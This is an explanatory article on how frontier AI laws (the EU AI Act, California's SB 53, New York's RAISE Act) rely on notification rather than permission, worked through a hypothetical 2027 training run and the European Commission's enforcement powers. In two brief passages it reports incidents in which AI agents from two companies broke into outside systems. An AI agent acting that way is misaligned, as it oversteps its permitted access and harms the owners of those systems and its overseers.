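# Notification rather than permission in frontier AI laws

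## Notice, registration and permission compared

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies developing the most capable AI models. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. These measures require developers to notify an authority, register or publish information, but none requires a company to get a government's consent before it trains a model. By contrast, a utility needs a permit before it lays the foundations of a nuclear reactor, and a drug company must at least give the regulator a month to object before its first trial on people.

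### Frontier models and compute

People in the field call a model "frontier" if it is among the most capable that anyone has built. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, narrows the term to models that are the largest yet by training computation and may also threaten national security. Statutes need a definition that a company can check. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian act, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share a two-part definition. The model must be a "foundation model", meaning that its developer trained it on broad data for general use and that people can adapt it to many tasks. Its training must also have used more than a fixed amount of computation.

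Development begins in earnest with a training run, the long computation that builds a model's general abilities. Software passes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make its predictions slightly better. The developer then fine-tunes the model with shorter rounds of training, which specialise it or change how it answers, and tests the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all of this as the life of a single model, beginning at the start of the large pre-training run. When a developer fine-tunes its own model, the result is therefore still the same model, and the count of computation does not restart.

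A company can release a model by letting people download the weights, or by giving them access over the internet while the weights stay on its own machines. EU law uses the term "placing on the market" for when a company first makes a model available in the Union in the course of business. California and New York law use "deployment", which means making the model available to third parties, so a company has not deployed a finished model if only its own engineers have used it, even for months.

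Lawmakers measure training runs in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals, such as a multiplication, and a compute threshold is the total above which a law applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to its class of most capable models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2×10^25, so GPT-4 exceeds the EU threshold but not the two states' thresholds.

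Legislators use compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which they would rather measure directly. Belfield argues for the proxy because developers know the size of a training run from the start, but often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even deployment. The AI Act's preamble relies on the same point, noting that training takes planning and "the upfront allocation of compute resources". But the European Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy", and Belfield's argument assumes that capabilities will keep rising with compute. If a better algorithm delivers the same capabilities with a tenth of the compute, a model with worrying capabilities can fall below the threshold.

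### Before training, before release, after harm

A legislature can attach a duty to the start of training, to release, or to harm that has already happened. Waiting for harm gives officials the best evidence, and much regulation began that way. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that the United States created its Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. They think waiting may fail with AI, because recovery may be impossible once a system surpasses human intelligence in general. This argument concerns the extreme case and is much weaker for fraud or faulty products, which courts routinely deal with after the fact.

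A checkpoint at release allows testing first, since the model exists by then. But a finished model can do damage while it is still inside the company, because thieves can copy the weights and staff may already be using it. That is a reason to move the checkpoint back towards training, as Belfield would like. However, Belfield's premise also makes early review harder. If developers often cannot say in advance what a run will produce, an official reviewing the plan has little to go on beyond the run's size, the company's forecasts and its security arrangements.

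### The scale of controls

Whichever moment a legislature picks, it can choose among controls that differ greatly in strictness. The lightest is a publication duty, which requires a developer to make information public but doesn't require any official to act on it. Notification requires the developer to tell an authority about an activity, which may go ahead without an answer. Registration requires a filing on record before the activity starts, but the authority cannot refuse a complete filing. A standstill adds a waiting period to a notification so that the authority can object before the activity starts. Permission, also called approval or licensing, makes the activity unlawful until an authority approves it.

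Four questions separate them.

| Control | Must the developer act before the activity? | Must it wait? | May an official refuse? | What if the official stays silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Depends on the law; often at the same moment | No | No | Nothing changes |
| Notification | Depends on the deadline | No | No | The activity goes ahead |
| Registration | Yes | Only until the filing is on record | Not if the filing is complete | The activity goes ahead |
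| Notification with a standstill | Yes | Yes, for a fixed period | Yes, by objecting in time | The activity may start when the period ends |
| Permission | Yes | Yes, until the decision | Yes | The activity remains unlawful |

The legal effect of an agency's silence determines who bears the consequences when the agency is slow or short of staff. Under a standstill, the applicant may proceed once the waiting period ends, so the public bears the risk that nobody read the file. A permission rule puts the burden of delay on the applicant, who can't proceed until the agency approves.

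American drug trials show how a standstill works. A company that wants to test an experimental drug on people sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect thirty days after the agency receives it, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold" or clears the trial sooner. FindLaw's 2025 copy of the rule confirms that no investigator may give the drug to a human subject until the application takes effect. If the agency doesn't respond within the thirty days, the trial may lawfully begin. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* describes a process that "gives reviewers little time to decide" whether studies should start or continue.

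Building a nuclear reactor requires permission. eCFR's *License required; limited work authorization*, the federal rule on reactor building, bars anyone from beginning construction until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has issued a construction permit or one of a few equivalents. If the commission does not respond, construction cannot begin. Much of the rule defines what counts as construction, which includes driving piles for a safety-related structure but not clearing land, digging or putting up fences. A permit requirement for training AI models would similarly have to specify which runs count, because developers usually carry out smaller experimental runs before the large one.

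The reactor example also shows that permission applies to a particular act. According to *Nuclear Power Plant*, a US government guide to the construction permit, the owner needs a further licence to operate the plant. Mark and Scher divide AI approval similarly, into separate decisions on training, releasing the weights and offering access online. A government could therefore require a licence for release but not for training, or the reverse. Light controls at the start can also be combined with heavier ones later, since an authority that cannot refuse a notification may still have power to investigate the company, fine it or order a model off the market.

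Belfield treats some of these controls as stages that a government might pass through. Developers would first notify the state of planned training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually might need approval before starting a run. However, a legislature need not go through every stage, and could reasonably decide that notification is enough.

### A training run in 2027

A hypothetical company with yearly revenue of $2 billion does business in the EU, California and New York. On 31 December 2026 it finalizes the compute plan for a new model. It trains the model for 100 days, from 1 March to 8 June 2027, and releases it in all three places on 1 September.

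The model has 10^12 parameters (a trillion), and the company trains it on 5×10^13 tokens (fifty trillion). For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the European Commission offers a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the two halves of each training step. Passing a token forward through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much. For the example this gives

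6 × 10^12 × 5×10^13 = 3×10^26 FLOP.

A second method in the guidelines calculates a run's compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieves. One of the Commission's illustrations uses an Nvidia H100 chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 3×10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 70,000 chips, which is a large industrial project that a developer would only undertake deliberately.

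If the work proceeds at an even pace, the company performs 3×10^24 FLOP a day. It passes the EU threshold of 10^25 during day 4, on 4 March, and the American threshold of 10^26 during day 34, on 3 April. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, and a total 30 per cent below 3×10^26 would still be about twice the American threshold. Fine-tuning over the summer would add to the total.

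The crossing dates matter less because the EU duty and the state definitions also cover computation that a developer plans to use. In California and New York, the company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP. Because its revenue is well above the $500 million threshold in both states, it is a "large frontier developer", the category with the heaviest duties.

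For the training run, a publication duty at release would require nothing of the company until 1 September. Under notification, the company would write to an authority, perhaps in January, and start on 1 March whatever the reply. Registration would add one more filing to complete before that date. A thirty-day standstill like the FDA's would not delay the run if the company filed on the day it fixed the plan, because the wait would end on 30 January, a month before training. Only permission could push the start past 1 March, because the company would have to leave its chips idle until the authority decided.

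### Where the four measures stand

The example falls in 2027 because by then all three enacted laws apply.

- The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had powers to enforce them, including by fines, since 2 August 2026.
- SB 1047 never became law. The California legislature passed it in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened an expert working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).
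- SB 53 is the milder successor. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin records in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
- The RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, the day after the example company fixes its plan. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal briefing, gives the earlier steps: the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, the governor signed it on 19 December, and on 27 March 2026 signed an amendment negotiated with lawmakers. Registration was already open by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

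Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York acts as legislation built around transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' written accounts of how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

"Notification" describes the EU law strictly and the state laws only loosely. The European Commission's *Article 52*, in the official text as it stood in July 2026, gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold. The article doesn't require a waiting period or approval. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information when they release a model. New York has a similar requirement and also requires the company to register. SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training without requiring the state's consent. Developers in California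 and New York must also notify a state office of serious safety incidents after they occur. Neither state requires the example company to tell officials that a training run will begin on 1 March.

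## The EU duty to notify the Commission of a training run

The EU requires the example company to tell officials about its run, and on the Commission's reading it must do so well before 1 March. Article 51 of the AI Act defines the models concerned, and Article 52 contains the duty to notify and the decisions the Commission can take in reply. The duty falls on the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

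### The models concerned

The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the official text as it stood in July 2026, sets out two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk class. The model can have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article provides for tests and benchmarks to establish high-impact capabilities, but the only figure in it so far is for compute. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities.

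Article 52 ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities, not directly to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Read literally, it would cover a developer that matched the best models on the market with only 8×10^24 FLOP. But the Commission writes on its AI Act help desk that it does not expect notifications from developers below the threshold unless it has itself designated their model. This makes the duty easy to check, but it leaves out unusually efficient models, for which compute is a poor proxy for capability.

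The EU's 2026 revision of the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change the threshold or the notification procedure. The European Commission's consolidated text labels every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and neither Article 51 nor Article 52 has a label. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026), the revision postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, and added new prohibitions.

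The Commission could still change the figure without a new law, through a delegated act, and Article 51 obliges it to do so when the state of the art requires it. In October 2025, the Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six reports on classifying models, and MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists the compute thresholds among their subjects. If the figure rose tenfold, the presumption would no longer cover a model the size of GPT-4, but it would still cover the example company's.

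### When notice falls due

A provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when it "becomes known that it will be met". The first date can be calculated, because the run passes 10^25 FLOP on a particular day. The second depends on what the provider knows, and Article 52 doesn't define when a provider counts as knowing.

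Recital 112, in the Act's preamble, gives some guidance on this duty. Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its reading, but they don't create duties. In the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Recital 112*, the two-week limit is "especially relevant" to the compute threshold because developers allocate compute in advance and can therefore know before training is complete whether their model will meet the threshold.

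The European Commission goes further in its July 2025 guidelines, reasoning that providers should estimate their total compute before starting the large pre-training run, because they plan and allocate compute before then. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission within two weeks, so a notice can fall due before any training has happened.

The Commission added that last step itself. The recital refers to providers knowing before training ends, not before it starts. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. A developer could argue that planning a run doesn't amount to knowing that the model will meet the threshold, since runs fail and companies cut them short. This argument would be weak for the example company, which would have to abandon its run within four days to stay under the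 threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.1×10^25 FLOP would have a better case. The guidelines also stretch the Act's wording, because under them notice may be due once a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement, which is a lower bar than knowing that it will.

The Commission applied this reading when the duty took effect on 2 August 2025. It expected notices within two weeks from companies that had trained such a model for later release, were training one, or planned to train one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* more loosely tells providers to notify "when developing" a model with systemic risk, which could mean almost any time before release. But the help desk repeats that providers should make their estimate before a large pre-training run, so the looser phrase is probably shorthand.

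For the example company, the difference between the triggers comes to about two months.

| Event that starts the two weeks | Last day for notice | State of the run on that day |
|---|---|---|
| The company fixes its compute plan on 31 December 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 46 days before the start |
| The company first estimates its compute on 28 February 2027, the eve of the run | 14 March 2027 | Day 14, about 14 per cent complete |
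| The run passes 10^25 FLOP on 4 March 2027, if only the "is met" trigger counted | 18 March 2027 | Day 18, about 18 per cent complete |

The middle row, a variation on the example, shows that the Act doesn't guarantee notice before training. A provider that learned the size of its run at the last moment could lawfully notify during the run. However, a company that reserves 70,000 chips for 100 days knows roughly what they are for, and the Commission would be unlikely to believe one that claimed otherwise. By the same reasoning, a company that had signed for the chips in the autumn might have known the size of its run before 31 December. The example assumes that the size was undecided until then.

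Early notice is also hard to reconcile with a wider dispute over whether the Act covers models still in testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported this dispute after AI agents from two companies broke into outside systems.

### Estimating the compute

Since the duty depends on the provider's own estimate of the computation used, the European Commission's guidelines include an annex on how to make one. The estimate is cumulative and, as a general rule, includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, from pre-training through fine-tuning. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a provider can't lower the total by using the faster, less precise arithmetic that modern chips offer.

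Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, can add a lot. Unless the data is publicly accessible, the provider must count the computation that produced it, including the part spent on samples it later threw away. Suppose the example company had used an earlier trillion-parameter model to write 5×10^13 tokens and kept the best tenth. Writing needs only the forward pass, at about two operations per parameter for each token, so this would add

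2 × 10^12 × 5×10^13 = 10^26 FLOP

and raise the company's total by a third. The compute that went into training the earlier model would stay out of the count.

Providers can also leave out the compute used for testing, failed experiments and exploratory research that helps the model only through what the engineers learn. The same goes for training separate reward models, which grade a model's answers during fine-tuning. In distillation, where a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, the compute used to train the stronger model doesn't count either. A distilled model can therefore stay well below the threshold while inheriting much of the stronger model's ability.

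The annex gives two methods for calculating total training compute, and both give about 3×10^26 FLOP for the example company. The hardware method uses the number of chips, their speed and the running time. The architecture method multiplies the operations in one full pass through the model by the number of passes in training. For large dense language models, the annex simplifies this to six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute (1.3×10^23 FLOP) than one with 3.8 billion (7.5×10^22 FLOP) because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

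The shortcut overestimates the compute for "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. If the example company's model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the total would be about 3×10^25 FLOP, still above the EU threshold but below the American ones. Providers of sparse models have to count the operations in a pass more carefully or use the hardware method.

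Providers may choose any method, as long as they document their assumptions and judge the result to be within the 30 per cent margin. The margin makes no difference to the example company, but it matters for smaller runs. A developer that estimates 9×10^24 FLOP, and therefore does not notify the Commission, could be within the margin and still finish at 1.17×10^25 FLOP.

The Commission requires developers whose models are below the 10^25 FLOP threshold to keep tracking actual and expected compute, during training and for the rest of the model's life. If the total is on course to exceed the threshold, they must notify the Commission then. The "is met" trigger covers developers whose forecast was honest but too low.

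### What the company files

Providers file through a secure online platform called EU SEND. Article 52 requires the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this as the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations.

The example company could write this on a single page. It would report 3.0×10^26 FLOP and explain that it multiplied six by the planned numbers of parameters and tokens. Strictly, the figure should include the fine-tuning planned for the summer, but adding less than 5×10^24 FLOP, half the threshold for the systemic-risk class, would not change the total at two significant figures.

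The Commission learns little from the notice beyond the fact that a very large training run is coming. The notice need not contain a safety plan. Unless the company wants to contest the classification, the guidelines also do not ask for the run's start date, a forecast of the model's capabilities, or the measures that protect the weights from theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page on the procedure, lists safety frameworks and model reports as separate submissions under a voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with the Act.

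A bare notice still has some use. The AI Office encourages providers to cooperate with it informally during training, and it can't easily seek that cooperation for a run it doesn't know about. But the cooperation is voluntary, and the Commission must use its separate investigation powers to demand more information.

A company notifies the Commission only once for each model. Later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, even under a new name, so the example company would not file again for an upgraded version in 2028. If another company modifies the model, that company may itself become a provider. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or more than 10^26 FLOP in this example. If the second company can't know or estimate the original figure, the cutoff for a model with systemic risk is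 instead a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. A company whose modification of one of the most capable models passes either test must also notify the Commission.

### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

A provider can attach arguments to its notice that the model, despite being above the threshold, exceptionally does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof and, under the guidelines, must offer substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that it does.

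The more promising route is to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model doesn't exist yet. Developers can make these forecasts with scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, data, training techniques and expected use of tools, so contesting the classification means disclosing far more than accepting it.

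Which models count as "most advanced" changes as the field progresses, and the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer that repeated GPT-4's training run in 2027, at 2×10^25 FLOP, would have to notify, but could point to many stronger models to argue that its own is not among the most advanced. The example company would struggle to make that argument, because its training run uses thirty times the threshold and it is presumably trying to build a competitive model.

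A provider can also concede that its model is among the most capable but argue that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason. Safeguards don't count as such a reason. If a provider trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, the Commission regards the risk as reduced but still present, so the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. This makes sense for a rule about who must manage risks. If safeguards were enough to avoid the classification, a provider that had them would no longer have a duty to maintain them.

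The provider is supposed to present its arguments with the notice, but if the notice is due before training, it can rest only on forecasts. Developers often can't say in advance what a run will produce, and this uncertainty counts against them because the presumption stands until they rebut it. According to the European Commission's help-desk answers, however, the Commission may consider evidence that a provider submits later and may attach conditions for a future reassessment to its decision.

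Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The provider also has a right to see the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps, and contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties.

### What an answer decides

Article 52 does not require a company to delay training while the Commission reviews its notification. Suppose the example company notifies the Commission on 14 January and argues that its model should not be classified as a systemic-risk model. Training starts on 1 March whether the Commission accepts the arguments, rejects them or never replies. If the Commission rejects them, it confirms the presumed classification, and if it never replies, the presumption stands. If it accepts them, the company is free of the extra duties for systemic-risk models from the day it learns of the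 decision.

Rejecting a company's arguments against classification is the closest the Commission can come to a refusal in this procedure, and it leaves the company in the same position as when it filed. An FDA clinical hold, by contrast, stops the trial. Article 52 does not let the Commission block a training run because it is too large or its precautions are inadequate. The Commission likewise describes its decisions as determining only whether the model belongs in the class and whether the related obligations apply.

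Providers of models with systemic risk must still evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The European Commission applies these obligations from the moment a model meets the condition, which for the example company would be 4 March, the day the run passes 10^25 FLOP. An acceptance decision removes the obligations only while its basis holds. If the facts change substantially, or the provider learns that its information was seriously incomplete or wrong, the provider must notify again and the Commission may reverse the decision.

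### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also put a model in the class without a notice, on two grounds that take effect at different times.

If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission may designate the model when it finds out. The systemic-risk duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the provider gains nothing by not notifying, and it may also face a fine.

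The other ground covers models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whatever their compute. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria from an annex to the Act. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the compute, and the model's autonomy and use of tools. In this case the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider must wait at least six months to ask for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

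The Act relies on this second power to cover efficient and distilled models that fall below the threshold. The power will probably take effect late. A developer below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to file anything before training, so the Commission will usually learn what such a model can do only once people are using it.

The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's appointment. The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026, so this channel was not operating during the duty's first year.

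### Notices so far, and the public list

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. As of early December 2026 there was no sign of a published list or an official count of notifications, and the Commission mentioned neither when it announced the start of enforcement in July.

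After the incidents with AI agents, the Commission also declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to the German article *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"; Cornelißen, 2026).

The AI Office seems to have its own working list of providers of models with systemic risk. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked these providers additional questions. It must have decided who belonged in that group, but it could have done so from notifications or from public knowledge of who builds the largest models.

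There is no public case of a late or missing notice. The European Commission's wording suggests that some providers were slow, though it named none. It called the notification one of the Act's "straightforward" duties and wrote that it expected providers to send notices "without any further delay". The Commission could not fine a late provider until August 2026, although it could already designate models.

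Outsiders can't work out the number of notifications from product launches. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act. Since the Commission treats later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model, a product launched in 2026 may still fall under that grace period, and only the developer may know which run it came from. If no notice is public, the provider may have breached the duty, the product may be an older model under a new name, or the Commission may have received a notice and not disclosed it.

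## What the European Commission can do after a notice

Once the example company's notice arrives on 14 January 2027, the Commission can question the company, test its model, demand safeguards, keep the model off the EU market and impose fines. Most of these powers are of little use until a model exists, and the most severe ones affect its sale in the EU, so the company could continue training the model.

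### The duties on the most capable models

The Commission reads Article 55 of the AI Act as binding the example company from 4 March. The article's duties, which include evaluating the model and protecting it against attack, centre on systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it gave as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

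Providers of every general-purpose model, risky or not, must also prepare technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

In its guidelines, the European Commission expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". For the example company, this would mean protecting the half-trained weights from theft in April as well as the finished model in September.

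Article 55 sets no limit on acceptable risk, either by prohibiting specific capabilities or by setting a maximum probability of disaster. A provider could evaluate its model carefully, find serious dangers, reduce them somewhat and still not know from the Act whether it may continue.

### Who decides whether a risk is acceptable

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills this gap by leaving the decision to the provider. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drafted the Code, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*). The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the Article 55 duties and requires each signatory to write a safety framework with its own criteria for accepting systemic risk.

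The signatory then applies those criteria to its model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the central rule that signatories may proceed with developing a model, making it available or using it only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". Because the rule covers development, it can stop a training run. If the example company had signed the Code and concluded in April that its half-trained model posed an unacceptable risk, it could not simply have continued training. However, the company itself would have written the test, run it and judged the result, so the arrangement resembles a permission rule under which applicants decide their own applications.

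The AI Office receives reports on these decisions but does not approve them. The Code gives a signatory four weeks from its notice to finalise its framework, and five working days after that to give the AI Office access to it. If the example company had notified on 14 January, it would have to finish the framework by 11 February, before training starts. The second document, the model report, describes the model, the risks the provider found and its reasons for proceeding. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, which for the example company is 1 September. A provider acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it submits an interim report. The AI Office may therefore see the company's general rules before the training run but not see the company's findings about the model until the day customers get access.

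Responsibility for the judgement also lies within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the Code's requirement that providers assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. Providers must give the people assigned these tasks enough money, staff, information and computing power. This makes it harder for a company to claim afterwards that nobody was in charge, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a say in the judgement.

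There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with providers. They know their models best, and Bertuzzi notes that there is no scientific consensus on how to prevent harm at scale, so officials would have little to base a common standard on. But a company that has paid for a very large training run has a strong interest in finding the result acceptable. In November 2026, signatories to an open letter to EU leaders objected that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results for itself (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

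Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the Code. If Meta provides a model with systemic risk, it must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show that it complies by some means other than the Code. The Code's deadlines and its rule on unacceptable risk do not bind a company that hasn't signed.

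### From questions to a recall

The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request documents and information (*Article 91*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). It only has to show that it needs the material to check compliance, not that there has been a breach or that there is a danger. It could use such a request to ask for much of what the notice leaves out. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a provider that refuses can be fined for the refusal alone. But the provider would not have to pause the training run while it answered.

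The AI Office can also test a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation if the provider's information is not enough to assess compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk", and must set out the facts and its reasons.

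Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so in principle evaluators could test a copy before training ends, without the company having to stop the run. A copy of the example company's model saved on 15 April would already have had about 1.4×10^26 FLOP of training.

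The European Commission can demand changes under *Article 93*, but the conditions differ by measure. It may request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of an EU representative by foreign providers, but that clause does not include Article 55. The Commission may demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not set that condition and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", as all measures under the article must be.

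On a literal reading, the Commission could ask for a recall without an evaluation but could not ask for a new safeguard without one. Relying on that reading would be unwise, because EU measures must be proportionate, and a company that lost access to the whole EU market would ask the Court of Justice to examine the evidence. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman also said these measures were reserved for "extreme cases", as Cornelißen reports.

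The effect of a recall depends on how the provider released the model. A provider that keeps the weights on its own machines can cut off European users within hours. Once people have downloaded the weights, the provider can stop offering them but can't retrieve the copies.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The provider could, for example, promise to delay a later stage of training, but it would have to make the offer itself.

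Finally, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke its obligations, for example by failing to notify, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the example company, with yearly revenue of $2 billion, the maximum would be about $60 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

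| Power | What the Commission needs first | Could it stop a training run? | Could it keep a model off the EU market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | A need to check compliance | No | No |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | No | No |
| Request safeguards (Article 93) | An evaluation raising serious and substantiated concern | Perhaps, once there is a model to evaluate | Perhaps, if release depends on the safeguard |
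| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Necessity and appropriateness | No | Yes |
| Fine the provider (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | No, though the prospect may deter | No |

The Commission could perhaps request a pause in training, because Article 93 doesn't limit the safeguards it may request. But it could not do so before 1 March, because there would be no model to evaluate, and a concern about the size of the training run would not be enough. The company could also give up its plans for an EU release and finish training for its other markets, which would leave the Commission with little power over a developer based outside the EU.

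### Models that are not yet on the market

These powers apply to providers, which the Act defines as placing a general-purpose AI model on the market, so a company in the middle of a training run may not be one. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act. The example company's lawyers could use these passages to argue that almost nothing in the Act applies to the company until 1 September.

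The Commission's guidelines, however, support applying safety duties before a model's release. They treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle, and they cite a recital under which providers should take measures "along the entire model’s lifecycle". Article 52 gives this reading some support, since a duty to notify once a provider knows that a model *will* meet the threshold would make little sense if the law did not apply to models until release. But legislators could have wanted early notice without wanting every safety duty to start early, and neither a recital nor the Commission's guidelines can override an article of the Act.

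The two sets of passages are consistent if the exemption protects models that never leave the laboratory, while a provider that brings a model to market must have managed its risks from the start of training. Pistillo similarly distinguishes the question of whether the Act covers a model at all from the question of what the provider of a covered model must do before release. On this reading, the example company's duties in April depend on what it does in September. The Commission could penalise the company after release for neglecting risks during training, but would find it much harder to intervene at the time, because the company could still say that it might never sell the model in Europe.

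A model used inside the company is a harder case. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 was available internally for six months before its public release, and a developer may keep its best model to itself for longer. Pistillo argues that the Act probably covers such use, because it covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use in the Union", and a recital says that a model built into a system already in service should count as placed on the market. If the example company's engineers in Europe used the finished model in June through an internal coding assistant, the model would then legally be on the market, even though no customer had seen it.

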